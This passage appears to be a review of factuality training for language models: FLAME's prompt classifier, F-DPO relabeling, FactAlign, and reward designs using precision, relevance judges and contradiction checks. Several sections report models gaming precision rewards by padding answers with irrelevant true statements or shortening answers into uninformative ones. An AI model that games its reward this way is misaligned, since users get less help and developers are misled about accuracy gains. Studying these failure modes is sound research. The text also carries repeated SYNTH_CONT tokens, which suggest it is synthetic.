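$h(y)$ is the helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and $f(y)$ is factual precision from 0 to 1, so a difference of 20 percentage points in precision counts as much as one point of helpfulness. With the original accordion scores, A gets 6.83, B 7.75, C 6.58 and D 5.33, so B is preferred and D is rejected. B and D differ in accuracy but differ more in helpfulness, and training on this pair no longer discourages A, the response with the most false claims.

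Lin and colleagues tested these methods on the model with human SFT answers, so none of the results is for the full FLAME recipe:

| How they chose the factuality pairs | Number of pairs | Win rate | Precision on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest precision | 3,315 | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| All pairs with a large enough gap | 5,126 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Highest and lowest combined score | 6,340 | 50.1% | 45.1% |

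The differences are too small to favor any of the methods. In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues report "no obvious improvement" in factuality. If half of the training draws come from each set, adding factuality pairs doesn't increase the amount of accuracy training. The model then sees each factuality pair fewer times, about 4.8 with the standard method, 3.1 with all pairs and 2.5 with the combined score. The scorer's mistakes may also limit the benefit of the extra pairs.

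The pair counts show roughly how much the helpfulness filter removes. The combined score has no such filter and yields at most one pair per fact-seeking prompt, so its 6,340 pairs mean that at least 6,340 of the 20,000 prompts are fact-seeking. That is 32%, the same share as among the SFT prompts, so 6,340 is probably close to the full number. The standard method kept 3,315 pairs from the same prompts, so the filter, together with any ties in precision, removed about half of the possible factuality pairs.

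Lin and colleagues justify FLAME's separate scores for helpfulness and accuracy by arguing that a single score tends to give accuracy too little weight. Yet the combined score did about as well, and they conclude that a single reward might also work in reinforcement learning. An explicit weight on accuracy may matter more than keeping the two scores separate. But the combined-score variant apparently changed only the factuality pairs and left the 18,454 instruction-following pairs in the mixture, so it didn't test whether pairs built from one combined score could replace both sets.

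## Applying factuality training only to fact-seeking prompts

Factual precision suits a biography, where every claim should be true, but not a story, where most claims are meant to be invented. For example, the prompts that Lin and colleagues use in FLAME include a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. If a response names the pig Percy and has him build a rocket out of a bathtub, a checker counts both claims as errors because no encyclopedia supports them.

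Suppose one story makes 20 claims and only one is true, so its precision is 5%. Another story opens with a paragraph on the moon's distance, gravity and craters, so 6 of its 20 claims are true and its precision is 30%. The second story would be the preferred response in a factuality pair, and many such pairs could teach the model to add factual passages to its stories. FLAME's helpfulness filter would drop this pair only if the judge's grades for the two stories differed by more than 0.5.

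Opinion questions have a similar problem. If a user asks whether the internet's focus on engagement is the root of most of its problems, a model that argues for a position makes claims that no source can confirm or refute. A reply that only says that many websites sell advertising gets a perfect factuality score without answering the question.

Advice may contain nothing to check. "Put ice on the knee" is an instruction, neither true nor false, and some claim extractors leave such sentences out. The extractor in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* skips opinions, suggestions, advice and personal experiences, as well as code blocks and pure math. A page of good advice could then have no claims at all, and its precision would be zero divided by zero. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, avoid this by adding one to the denominator:

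$$R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{F}{T+1}$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. An answer with no claims scores 0, and a single true claim raises that to 0.5, even if it is irrelevant to the request. Chen and colleagues train only on fact-seeking prompts. On requests for advice, this formula would reward the model for inserting trivia.

### FLAME's yes-or-no question

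FLAME sorts the prompts before any of this can happen. The SFT model does the sorting without any extra training as a classifier, by answering yes or no to whether it needs "the factual knowledge from Wikipedia" to reply. Lin and colleagues give these examples, among others:

| Fact-seeking | Not fact-seeking |
|---|---|
| Information about the Commodore 64, an early home computer | How a child would feel after falling over |
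| Solving a cubic equation by Cardano's method | A dinner-table story containing the words "zombie" and "ethernet" |
| The principles of UHPLC-MS, a technique for chemical analysis | Whether the internet's focus on engagement causes most of its problems |
| The significance of the American Revolution | What went into the assistant's own creation |

Two of these labels are debatable. The cubic equation has a right answer, but the model has to calculate it. Wikipedia explains Cardano's method but is unlikely to list this equation's roots.

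Answering the question about the assistant's creation requires facts, such as who built it and what data they used, which a model can easily make up. Because the label is "no", FLAME keeps the human answer for SFT. This trains the model to repeat a person's account of how an assistant was created, which is the kind of outside knowledge that FLAME is designed to keep out of fact-seeking answers.

Lin and colleagues don't report how often the classifier matches human labels. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the model, it classified 253 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts as fact-seeking, close to the original 241. The total therefore seems fairly stable, although the two versions could classify many individual prompts differently.

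### Training with and without the classifier

To test whether sorting the prompts helps, Lin and colleagues removed it from each stage of training. For SFT, they gave every prompt one human answer and ten from the pretrained model, and sampled the two sources equally often. As a result, half the training on story requests used the pretrained model's answers, and half the training on fact-seeking prompts used human answers. For DPO, they built factuality pairs from all prompts and started from the ordinary SFT model rather than FLAME's.

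The table shows win rates for the SFT models against the ordinary SFT model, and for the DPO models against the conventional baseline, which was trained without factuality pairs. Claim counts are averages per biography, with correct claims listed before wrong ones.

| Stage | Where factuality training applies | Win rate | Biography precision | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | All prompts | 47.6% | 48.4% | 20.5, 21.4 |
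| SFT | Fact-seeking prompts | 51.2% | 49.5% | 19.9, 19.5 |
| DPO | Nowhere (baseline) | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6, 35.0 |
| DPO | All prompts | 46.8% | 46.8% | 21.7, 25.3 |
| DPO | Fact-seeking prompts | 51.7% | 45.0% | 23.7, 30.3 |
| DPO | Fact-seeking sentences in answers to fact-seeking prompts | 51.3% | 42.9% | 25.5, 36.8 |

(Lin and colleagues give 44.9% instead of 45.0% for the same DPO model in their main results.)

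The classifier improved both helpfulness and precision in SFT, but in DPO it improved helpfulness and somewhat reduced precision. When DPO was run without the classifier, the win rate fell by 4.9 points, while the precision of biographies rose by 1.8 points to 46.8%, with 5.0 fewer wrong claims and 2.0 fewer correct ones. That precision is close to the 47.1% of the model trained on factuality pairs alone.

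Surprisingly, ranking stories by precision improved biographies. The model may have learned to make fewer claims in general, since its biographies shrank from 54 claims to 47. The balance of the training data may also have changed. About a third of the prompts are fact-seeking, so using all prompts could roughly triple the number of factuality pairs. If every pair is equally likely to be drawn, the factuality pairs' share of training would rise from 15% to about 35%, leaving less training for helpfulness. If training always draws half its pairs from each set, the share wouldn't change, but most of the factuality pairs would be about stories, opinions and advice. Lin and colleagues don't report how many pairs they used in this run.

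The loss of helpfulness is also somewhat uncertain. If we treat the two DPO win rates as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 4.9-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive. The 3.6-point gap in SFT is weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues don't break the win rate down by type of prompt, so we can't tell whether the whole DPO loss fell on the 564 AlpacaEval prompts that the classifier rejected. If it did, the loss on those prompts would be about 7 points.

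In Lin and colleagues' DPO results, applying factuality training only to fact-seeking prompts protects helpfulness but keeps only part of the gain in accuracy. They describe identifying these prompts as the key to making training more factual, which is a broader claim than the results support. A developer building a reference tool might reasonably leave out the classifier that identifies them, to keep the full gain in accuracy.

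### Filtering sentences as well as prompts

Even a factual answer contains sentences that don't need checking, such as "Of course" before a description of the Commodore 64. Lin and colleagues therefore tried filtering sentences too, using the SFT model to classify whether each one contained factual knowledge from Wikipedia. Only the sentences that passed this filter counted toward the precision score used to choose factuality pairs.

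This removed nearly all the benefit. Precision on biographies fell to 42.9%, barely above the baseline, and the average number of wrong claims was slightly higher than the baseline's. Lin and colleagues think the sentence classifier made too many mistakes and added noise to the scores.

Their examples support this. In an answer about the American Revolution, the classifier passed a sentence about how its ideals still inspire people around the world, but rejected one about how it reminds ordinary people that they can make a difference, though neither is much of a factual claim. In the answer about the cubic equation $x^3 + 2x^2 - x - 1 = 0$, it passed the closing statement that the model had found the three roots. One of the supposed roots is $x=1$, which gives $1+2-1-1 = 1$ instead of 0. That statement does need checking, but by substituting the roots into the equation rather than comparing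 it with a Wikipedia passage.

Wrongly skipping a sentence can reverse a preference. Suppose an answer has 12 correct claims out of 20, and the filter skips a sentence containing 4 of the wrong ones. Its score rises from 60% to 75%, above the 70% of an answer with 14 correct claims out of 20. Enough random mistakes like this would make the factuality pairs nearly useless, which is consistent with a result so close to the baseline. Random mistakes wouldn't explain why the model made more errors than the baseline, but that difference is only 1.8 claims per biography and comes from a single run of each model.

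### Where one label per prompt fails

Many prompts ask for more than one thing, such as a funny birthday speech that mentions some events from 1944. Suppose one speech makes 5 historical claims, all correct, and 15 invented or personal ones, so its precision is 25%. Another gets 3 of its 5 historical claims right and makes 5 invented or personal ones, so its precision is 30%. If the classifier labels the prompt fact-seeking, the second speech becomes the preferred response in the factuality pair, even though it has worse history and fewer jokes. Otherwise, factuality training doesn't penalize the historical errors in either speech.

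Answers can contain factual claims even when the prompt doesn't seem to ask for any. A story set during the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 can put it in the wrong month, and a program can call a library function that doesn't exist. A classifier that sees only the request may reasonably label both requests as not fact-seeking. Including the programming request in factuality training wouldn't help much if the claim extractor skips code blocks, and running the program would be a better test of whether the function exists.

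The reference to Wikipedia is another limit. A question about a local bus route or the latest version of a program needs facts, but the literally correct answer to the classifier's question is "no". Excluding such questions is partly sensible, because FLAME's scorer also relies on Wikipedia, in a copy from December 2021, and would often mark true answers to them as false. But factuality training then misses questions on which the model may be especially likely to guess.

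A "yes" also doesn't mean that every claim in the answer can be checked against Wikipedia. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against web search and the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported.

The classifier can also misapply its own definition of a fact-seeking prompt. If it misses a fact-seeking prompt, SFT keeps the human answer and DPO gets no factuality pair, so the prompt receives the conventional training that FLAME is supposed to correct. If it mistakes a request for a story for a fact-seeking prompt, the model trains on its own stories in SFT and may learn to prefer the more factual ones in DPO.

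Even a fairly good classifier would make many such mistakes. In an invented example, 6,000 of 20,000 prompts are fact-seeking and the classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It finds 5,400 of the fact-seeking prompts and wrongly adds 1,400 others, so about one in five of the prompts it selects shouldn't be there. But removing the classifier would add all 14,000 of the others, and in Lin and colleagues' DPO experiment, going without one lowered the win rate by about 5 points. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of prompts wrongly added, adding a tenth of them would lower the win rate by only about half a point. The 600 fact-seeking prompts the classifier misses could matter more to a developer who cares mainly about accuracy.

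Lin and colleagues' tests would reveal few of these misses. Alpaca Fact contains only prompts that the classifier selected, so if the classifier tends to overlook a certain kind of question, that kind will be missing from both the training pairs and this test. The tests don't count false claims in answers to the other 564 AlpacaEval prompts. The classifier didn't select the biography and FAVA prompts, but they are mostly plain requests for information.

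### Later ways of choosing prompts and rewards

Xilun Chen and two others who worked on FLAME later gave up on this kind of sorting. Chen and colleagues asked a language model to pick out fact-seeking questions from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, but found the selection noisy and full of low-quality prompts. They instead had Llama 4 write 7,000 new prompts, showing it WildChat prompts as examples of what people ask and prompts from LongFact, a factuality benchmark, as examples of questions that need facts.

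They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these prompts, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. When the precision formula $F/(T+1)$ was the only reward, average precision on six sets of factual prompts rose from 45.0% to 69.7%. But a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

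Chen and colleagues then added a bonus of 0.1 whenever a language model judged the answer better than a reference answer. The win rate rose to 54.4%, while precision fell only slightly, to 68.1%. So even when training uses only fact-seeking prompts, a model rewarded for precision alone can raise its score with true statements that don't answer the question. All six test sets contain factual prompts, so these win rates don't measure the effect on stories or advice.

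*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also selects prompts from WildChat, but by a different rule. GPT-4.1 keeps a conversation if the recorded response contains verifiable facts, and the researchers then drop prompts for which they find fewer than three web pages. Checking the response can reveal facts that the request doesn't mention, and searching the web allows topics that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The paper doesn't compare this selection with FLAME's.

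The reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and the web pages, and 0 if it finds any. This would treat stories very differently from precision. No web page contradicts Percy's bathtub rocket, so every version of the story would normally earn 1. The training algorithm compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with those of other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

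Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer earns 1, the numerator is zero and the reward favors none of them (in practice, a small constant in the denominator avoids division by zero). A reward based on contradictions therefore has little effect when there is nothing to contradict. This follows from the formula, but the experiments didn't test it by training on stories.

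They compared this reward with one based on VeriScore, which measures the share of supported claims. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, and the last two columns are math and programming tests.

| Reward | False claims in biographies | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2% | 54.7 | 92.8 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 42.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 |
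| No contradictions | 45.8% | 53.9 | 93.4 | 86.1 |

Math and programming scores held up with both rewards. The paper suggests this is because the training prompts overlap little with those subjects. Scores for open-ended conversation fell with the VeriScore reward, although the smaller Qwen3-4B dropped only from 41.7 to 38.4 on AlpacaEval. The researchers also stopped training early when a benchmark score fell too far, which probably explains some of the stability.

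Restricting training by task avoids having to sort mixed prompts at all. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* applies its factuality reward to questions that require combining several facts. It adds a reward for the correct final answer to the average factuality score of the $N$ sentences in the model's reasoning:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

A language model scores each sentence $z_j$ by whether the evidence supports it. A correct answer earns credit separately from accurate reasoning, so the model being trained can't get the full reward with true but useless statements.

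Another approach is to keep all the prompts and change the judging criteria. *RLBFF* (2025) gives its reward model a written principle to apply to each response. On one benchmark, the principle is "accuracy of facts" for general chat and "correctness of answer" for math. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) similarly adds a sentence to the judge's instructions, to check for false or unsupported statements in the factuality category and for valid reasoning in math.

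In both cases the benchmark already labels each prompt with a category. A developer training on ordinary requests this way would have to assign the categories first, and the birthday speech would need one criterion for its dates and another for its jokes.

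## Other ways to gain accuracy without losing instruction following

FLAME needs new answers to thousands of prompts, a fact-checker to score them and a classifier to pick out the fact-seeking prompts. The share of factuality pairs in training sets the balance between accuracy and helpfulness. Other researchers control that balance by choosing how to label existing pairs, mixing in general data, using a reward with several terms, or adjusting the penalty for moving away from the original model.

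### Relabeling existing preference pairs

The cheapest option is to correct the pairs in a public preference dataset where raters preferred a false response. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* does this with a method called F-DPO, which starts from about 80,000 Skywork pairs. GPT-4o-mini labels each response as factual ($h=0$) or false ($h=1$). If the preferred response is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. If both have the same label, the original preference stands.

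The researchers also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three plausible errors, which gave them more pairs with one factual and one false response. After balancing, the mixture had 45,000 pairs. Only the rejected response is false in 20,000 pairs, both responses are factual in 15,000, and both are false in 10,000.

The researchers don't say how many pairs they had to swap. The 20,000 pairs must include the swapped ones, but they also include synthetic pairs and pairs that were already in the right order. The number of swaps would have shown how often ordinary preference data favors a false answer over a factual one.

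F-DPO also adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w)\big)\Big)$$

After swapping, $h_l - h_w$ is 1 if only the rejected response is false. Otherwise it is 0, and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. The recommended margin, $\lambda = 100$, is very large. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the gap $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ has reached 30. An ordinary pair then has a weight of $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.05$ in the next training step, so it has little effect. A pair with the margin has a weight of $\sigma(7) \approx 0.999$, and its weight stays near 1 until the gap gets close to 100. Later training therefore depends mostly on factuality.

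The researchers trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 10. These are averages over the seven models, calculated from the reported scores:

| Test prompts | Rating | Original model | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training data | Factuality | 6.70 | 6.67 | 7.53 |
| Held out from the training data | Helpfulness | 6.29 | 6.73 | 7.39 |
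| AlpacaEval | Factuality | 8.47 | 8.41 | 8.48 |
| AlpacaEval | Helpfulness | 8.16 | 8.11 | 8.19 |

F-DPO improved factuality and helpfulness ratings on held-out prompts similar to its training data, but hardly changed either on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval ratings were already high, which left less room for improvement. But Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest factuality gain on the held-out prompts, got slightly worse on AlpacaEval, falling from 8.48 to 8.33 for factuality and from 8.21 to 8.00 for helpfulness.

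GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so F-DPO may partly have trained models to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The labeling instructions count vague or incomplete responses as false, which could explain some of the gain in helpfulness. The factuality rating also seems to reward more than accuracy. On a test prompt requesting a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied, because it promoted illegal acts, and a 9 to F-DPO's refusal.

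The researchers compared the ratings with human judgments on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. On that test, Qwen2.5-14B picked the correct answer 50.0% of the time originally, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. These results are fairly good evidence that F-DPO helps a model recognize true statements, but not that the model makes fewer false claims when writing freely.

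The preferred responses are also off-policy, so they may contain facts the trained model lacks. In the FLAME pilot, DPO on such text made biographies much less accurate. The synthetic pairs should be safer because a correct answer and its altered copy have about the same style and amount of detail, so the model can't lower the loss just by writing in more detail. But most of the Skywork pairs aren't matched this way, and a single rating might not reflect the added details.

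Swapping and the margin both helped, by amounts that varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, the share of held-out answers rated below 5 was 30.2% after ordinary DPO, 28.0% with swapping alone, 15.0% with the margin alone and 8.4% with both. For Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone did about as well as the full method. It's less clear whether to keep the 10,000 pairs in which both responses are false, since training on them still makes one false response more likely. Leaving them out raised the average factuality rating in four of five models, but in three it also raised the share of answers rated below 5.

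### Mixing in general preference data

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, combine factuality data with general preference data, as FLAME does, but they don't need factuality pairs. They use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single responses labeled good or bad. With $s(y)$ defined as for DPO, and leaving out the weights for the two classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(s(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - s(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

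Here $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference overall. Training pushes $s(y)$ above $z_0$ for good responses and below it for bad ones.

Huang and Chen count a response as good if its F1@100 score, in which 100 supported claims count as full recall, is above 75%. (The paper's formula for recall counts all claims, but its scores are consistent with counting only supported ones.) A response with 70 correct claims out of 80 has a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 70%, which gives an F1@100 of 78%, so it counts as good. A response with 50 claims, all correct, scores only 67% and counts as bad, so a response needs detail as well as accuracy to be labeled good.

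That could encourage the model to accept a few errors in exchange for more facts. To counter this, the method applies the same loss to each sentence. A sentence counts as good only if all its claims are supported. In the 80-claim response, training then favors the response as a whole while discouraging the sentences that contain the 10 wrong claims. DPO would need a second version of every sentence to do this.

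The general data comes from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts from many domains with answers from several models. It is much larger than the factuality data. For each round of training, Huang and Chen wrote 30 factuality prompts on each of 38 topics. They trained for three rounds and sampled new responses each time.

They tested the models on LongFact, a set of factual questions, and asked for as much detail as possible. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10. Gemma-2B went from 67 claims per answer to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, so the average number of wrong claims rose from roughly 15 to 28. Gemma-2B's MT-Bench score improved from 4.41 to 5.70. Llama 3 8B, which had already been through Meta's preference training, gained more in precision, from 71.9% to 78.5%, and made fewer errors in slightly longer answers.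 Its MT-Bench score hardly changed, going from 7.38 to 7.44.

Huang and Chen also removed parts of the method for Gemma-2B, using a single round of training:

| Training | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.7% | 77.4% |
| General and factuality data | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| Both, without the sentence-level loss | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| General data only | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| Factuality data only | 61.3% | 65.7% |

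Training on factuality data alone lowered precision by almost 12 points. The model often repeated itself, which Huang and Chen attribute to overfitting. Training on general data alone raised F1@100 but lowered precision by 7.5 points, as we would expect if ordinary preference training adds more claims than the model can get right. Only the mixture raised F1@100 without lowering precision.

This doesn't show why the general data helps. Removing it also removes most of the training examples, so the model might have overfitted less if Huang and Chen had replaced it with more factuality data. They don't report MT-Bench scores for these runs, so the comparison shows that the mixture protects accuracy, but not how much it protects helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues also didn't get the published gain when they retrained the method without the general data.

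### Adding relevance to the reward

Online reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, so a developer can put several goals into one reward. Lin and colleagues had tried something similar offline when they chose FLAME's factuality pairs by a combined score. Chen and colleagues use three terms in their full reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

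$F$ is again the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The second term rewards detail. The last term adds $\mu$ if the original model judges the answer better than its own.

The first term looks like plain precision, but as Amatya and colleagues point out, it still favors more claims when precision is equal. Here are three answers with a precision of 80%:

| Correct claims | All claims | First term |
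|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 8 | 10 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| 40 | 50 | 40/51 = 0.78 |

The same formula shows when one more claim is worth adding. If the claim has probability $p$ of being supported, it raises the expected first term when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

For the answer with 8 correct claims out of 10, the threshold is 0.73, so adding a claim with a 75% chance of being right raises the expected reward even though it lowers the expected precision. A detail term with $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers the threshold to about 0.65, so more doubtful claims can also raise the expected reward. Neither term depends on whether a claim is relevant.

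Chen and colleagues tested different weights on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The figures are averages over six sets of factual prompts, with GPT-4o judging win rates against the original model:

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| First term and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
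| First term and judge ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term without the judge term produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The model had learned to add general, true statements that had little to do with the question. The judge term largely prevented this, but the problem returned when the detail term was large.

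Chen and colleagues chose the version without a detail term as their main model. Its answers still contain 23% more correct facts than the original model's, perhaps partly because the first term favors longer answers at equal precision. In one example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model makes up a founder and a number of annual emergency visits, while the trained model leaves both out and adds the hospital's address.

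They also tested offline DPO with pairs ranked by precision. It nearly matched the main model's precision, at 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, which is 16.6 points lower. That gap can't be attributed to online training alone, because the DPO pairs didn't use the relevance judge. The online model trained on the first term alone is a fairer comparison, and it won 43.5%. By that measure, adding the judge accounts for more than half of the gap. The DPO run also had no instruction-following pairs, so it doesn't test a mixture like FLAME's.

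Online training requires fast fact-checking. Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, using 32 H100 processors for the checker alone. They used different models for the training reward and the final tests, which reduces the risk that their model learned one checker's quirks. However, they did not have people check the answers.

### Penalizing contradictions while staying close to the original model

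*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if no contradiction is found and 0 otherwise. The reward has no separate term for helpfulness, so the usual penalty for moving away from the original model balances accuracy against helpfulness.

The exact solution behind DPO, which rescales each answer's original probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, also applies here and shows why this might work. All answers without contradictions have the same reward, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same. If the original model is twice as likely to give a full answer as a short one, and neither contains a contradiction, so is the ideal trained model. With $\beta = 0.001$, answers with a contradiction become $e^{1000}$ times less likely relative to the rest, so the ideal result is effectively the original model with those answers removed.

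Long answers are still at a disadvantage because they have more chances to contain a mistake. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting a web page, an answer with 10 independent claims avoids any contradiction 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21%. An answer with no factual claims always gets the full reward. Real training also doesn't reach the exact solution. In one test, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers when $\beta$ was 0.001, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B but 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so the right value apparently depends on the model.

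In the main run, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims the model dropped were unsupported. About five unsupported claims per biography remained. This isn't surprising, since the reward penalizes only contradictions, while the test also counts claims as unsupported when it finds no evidence for them.

The model also answered "I don't know" more often after training. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and things, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% when the prompt allowed that answer, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't erased the facts.

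The researchers measured general skills on ten benchmarks. The average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for Qwen3-4B. The VeriScore reward lowered these averages to 59.6 and 57.5. However, the result was different on IFEval, 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| VeriScore | 88.7 | 86.0 |
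| No contradictions | 85.2 | 84.7 |

So the method that best preserved ratings for open-ended conversation did slightly worse at following explicit instructions. With 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these drops are weak evidence of real harm. They still show why instruction following should be measured with more than one test.

Training Qwen3-8B with a reward based only on a language model's rating of overall quality raised the share of unsupported claims in its biographies from 76.2% to 80.4%. This is more direct evidence that training for general quality can make a model less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the rating by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale.

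A binary reward alone doesn't prevent the trade-off between accuracy and instruction following. Turning VeriScore into a binary reward with a 50% cutoff lowered the AlpacaEval score. So did rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction, because the model learned to write accurate but less relevant statements. Checking the whole answer for any contradiction worked better than either.

### Rewards for covering the right facts

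An answer can avoid errors by saying very little, or pad its score with facts nobody asked for. Some newer methods try to prevent both by specifying what a good answer should cover. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a weighted sum of three goals:

$$U = \alpha \cdot \text{Recall} + \beta \cdot \text{Precision} + \gamma \cdot H$$

Recall is the share of relevant, correct facts that the answer includes, $H$ is the answer's overall quality, and $\beta$ is a weight. If the question is about Leon Wildes, the attorney in Chen and colleagues' example, a list of facts about immigration law adds nothing to recall. During training, a prepared checklist of facts and a reward model for truthfulness replace web searches. The checklist is built from facts that the original model stated and the researchers verified. Like FLAME's self-generated answers, it lets the model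 earn reward without stating facts it never learned.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) similarly bases its reward on a rubric for each question that lists the information a long answer should contain. *Features as Rewards* (2026) instead computes a reward from the model's internal activations. It also counts the claims in each answer to check whether the model has reduced errors simply by saying less.

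*FARCA* (2026) rewards or penalizes specific parts of the output and gives less weight to unreliable fact-checks. It reports better factuality with strong reasoning performance. But reasoning scores are a poor substitute for instruction-following tests, since the VeriScore reward lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score while barely affecting its math performance.

### Comparing the trade-offs

The next table compares the four main methods, with figures from before and after training. FactAlign's claim counts are estimates based on its average precision and number of claims.

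| Method and model | What limits the loss of helpfulness | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-DPO, average of seven models | Original preferences, when both labels agree | Not reported | Not reported | AlpacaEval rating: 8.16, 8.19 |
| FactAlign, Llama 3 8B | General preference data | 87, 104 | 34, 29 | MT-Bench: 7.38, 7.44 |
| Precision with a relevance judge, Llama 3.1 8B | Bonus for beating the original answer | 23.5, 29.0 | 22.1, 10.8 | Win rate: 50.0%, 54.4% |
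| No contradictions, Qwen3-8B | Penalty for leaving the original model | 8.8, 8.6 | 21.2, 5.0 | AlpacaEval score: 54.7, 53.9 |

The rows use different prompts, fact-checkers and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that FactAlign and the contradiction reward produce different kinds of answers. FactAlign gives users more facts but still leaves many errors for them to find. The contradiction reward keeps about the same number of correct facts and removes most of the wrong ones, which seems better for readers who won't check the answer. F-DPO is probably the easiest to add to an existing training process, but without claim counts a developer can't tell which kind of answer it produces.

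## Whether the reported gains hold up under independent testing

Researchers who want to check FLAME have to rebuild it from its published description. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes an early attempt, made to compare FLAME with the paper's own method. About 63% of the claims in FLAME's answers were correct, compared with 57% for the method of Tian and colleagues and 78% for Mask-DPO. FLAME stated about a third fewer correct claims than Tian and colleagues' method and about half as many wrong ones. The comparison counted only claims, so it couldn't show whether FLAME keeps a model helpful. Researchers also have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

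In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported a much fuller test. They rebuilt five factuality methods and retrained FLAME at its original size, starting from Llama-2 70B. They trained the conventional baseline as well, so they could compare the two under the same conditions. The win rates below are against that baseline:

| Retrained model | Biography | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
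| Ordinary SFT | 53.9% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO (baseline) | 51.6% | 43.7% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| FLAME's SFT | 54.6% | 45.5% | 54.2% | 19.3% |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO (FLAME) | 54.2% | 46.2% | 50.9% | 37.7% |

In Amatya and colleagues' replication, FLAME beat the baseline by 2.6 points on biographies and 2.5 on Alpaca Fact, but scored 0.6 points lower on FAVA. The published gains were 5.6, 7.1 and 6.0 points. They count the accuracy claim as reproduced, noting that their FLAME model's biography score is above the published 47.9%. But all four retrained models scored higher on biographies than the originals, so FLAME's gain over the baseline is a better guide, and on biographies that gain is a little under half the published figure.

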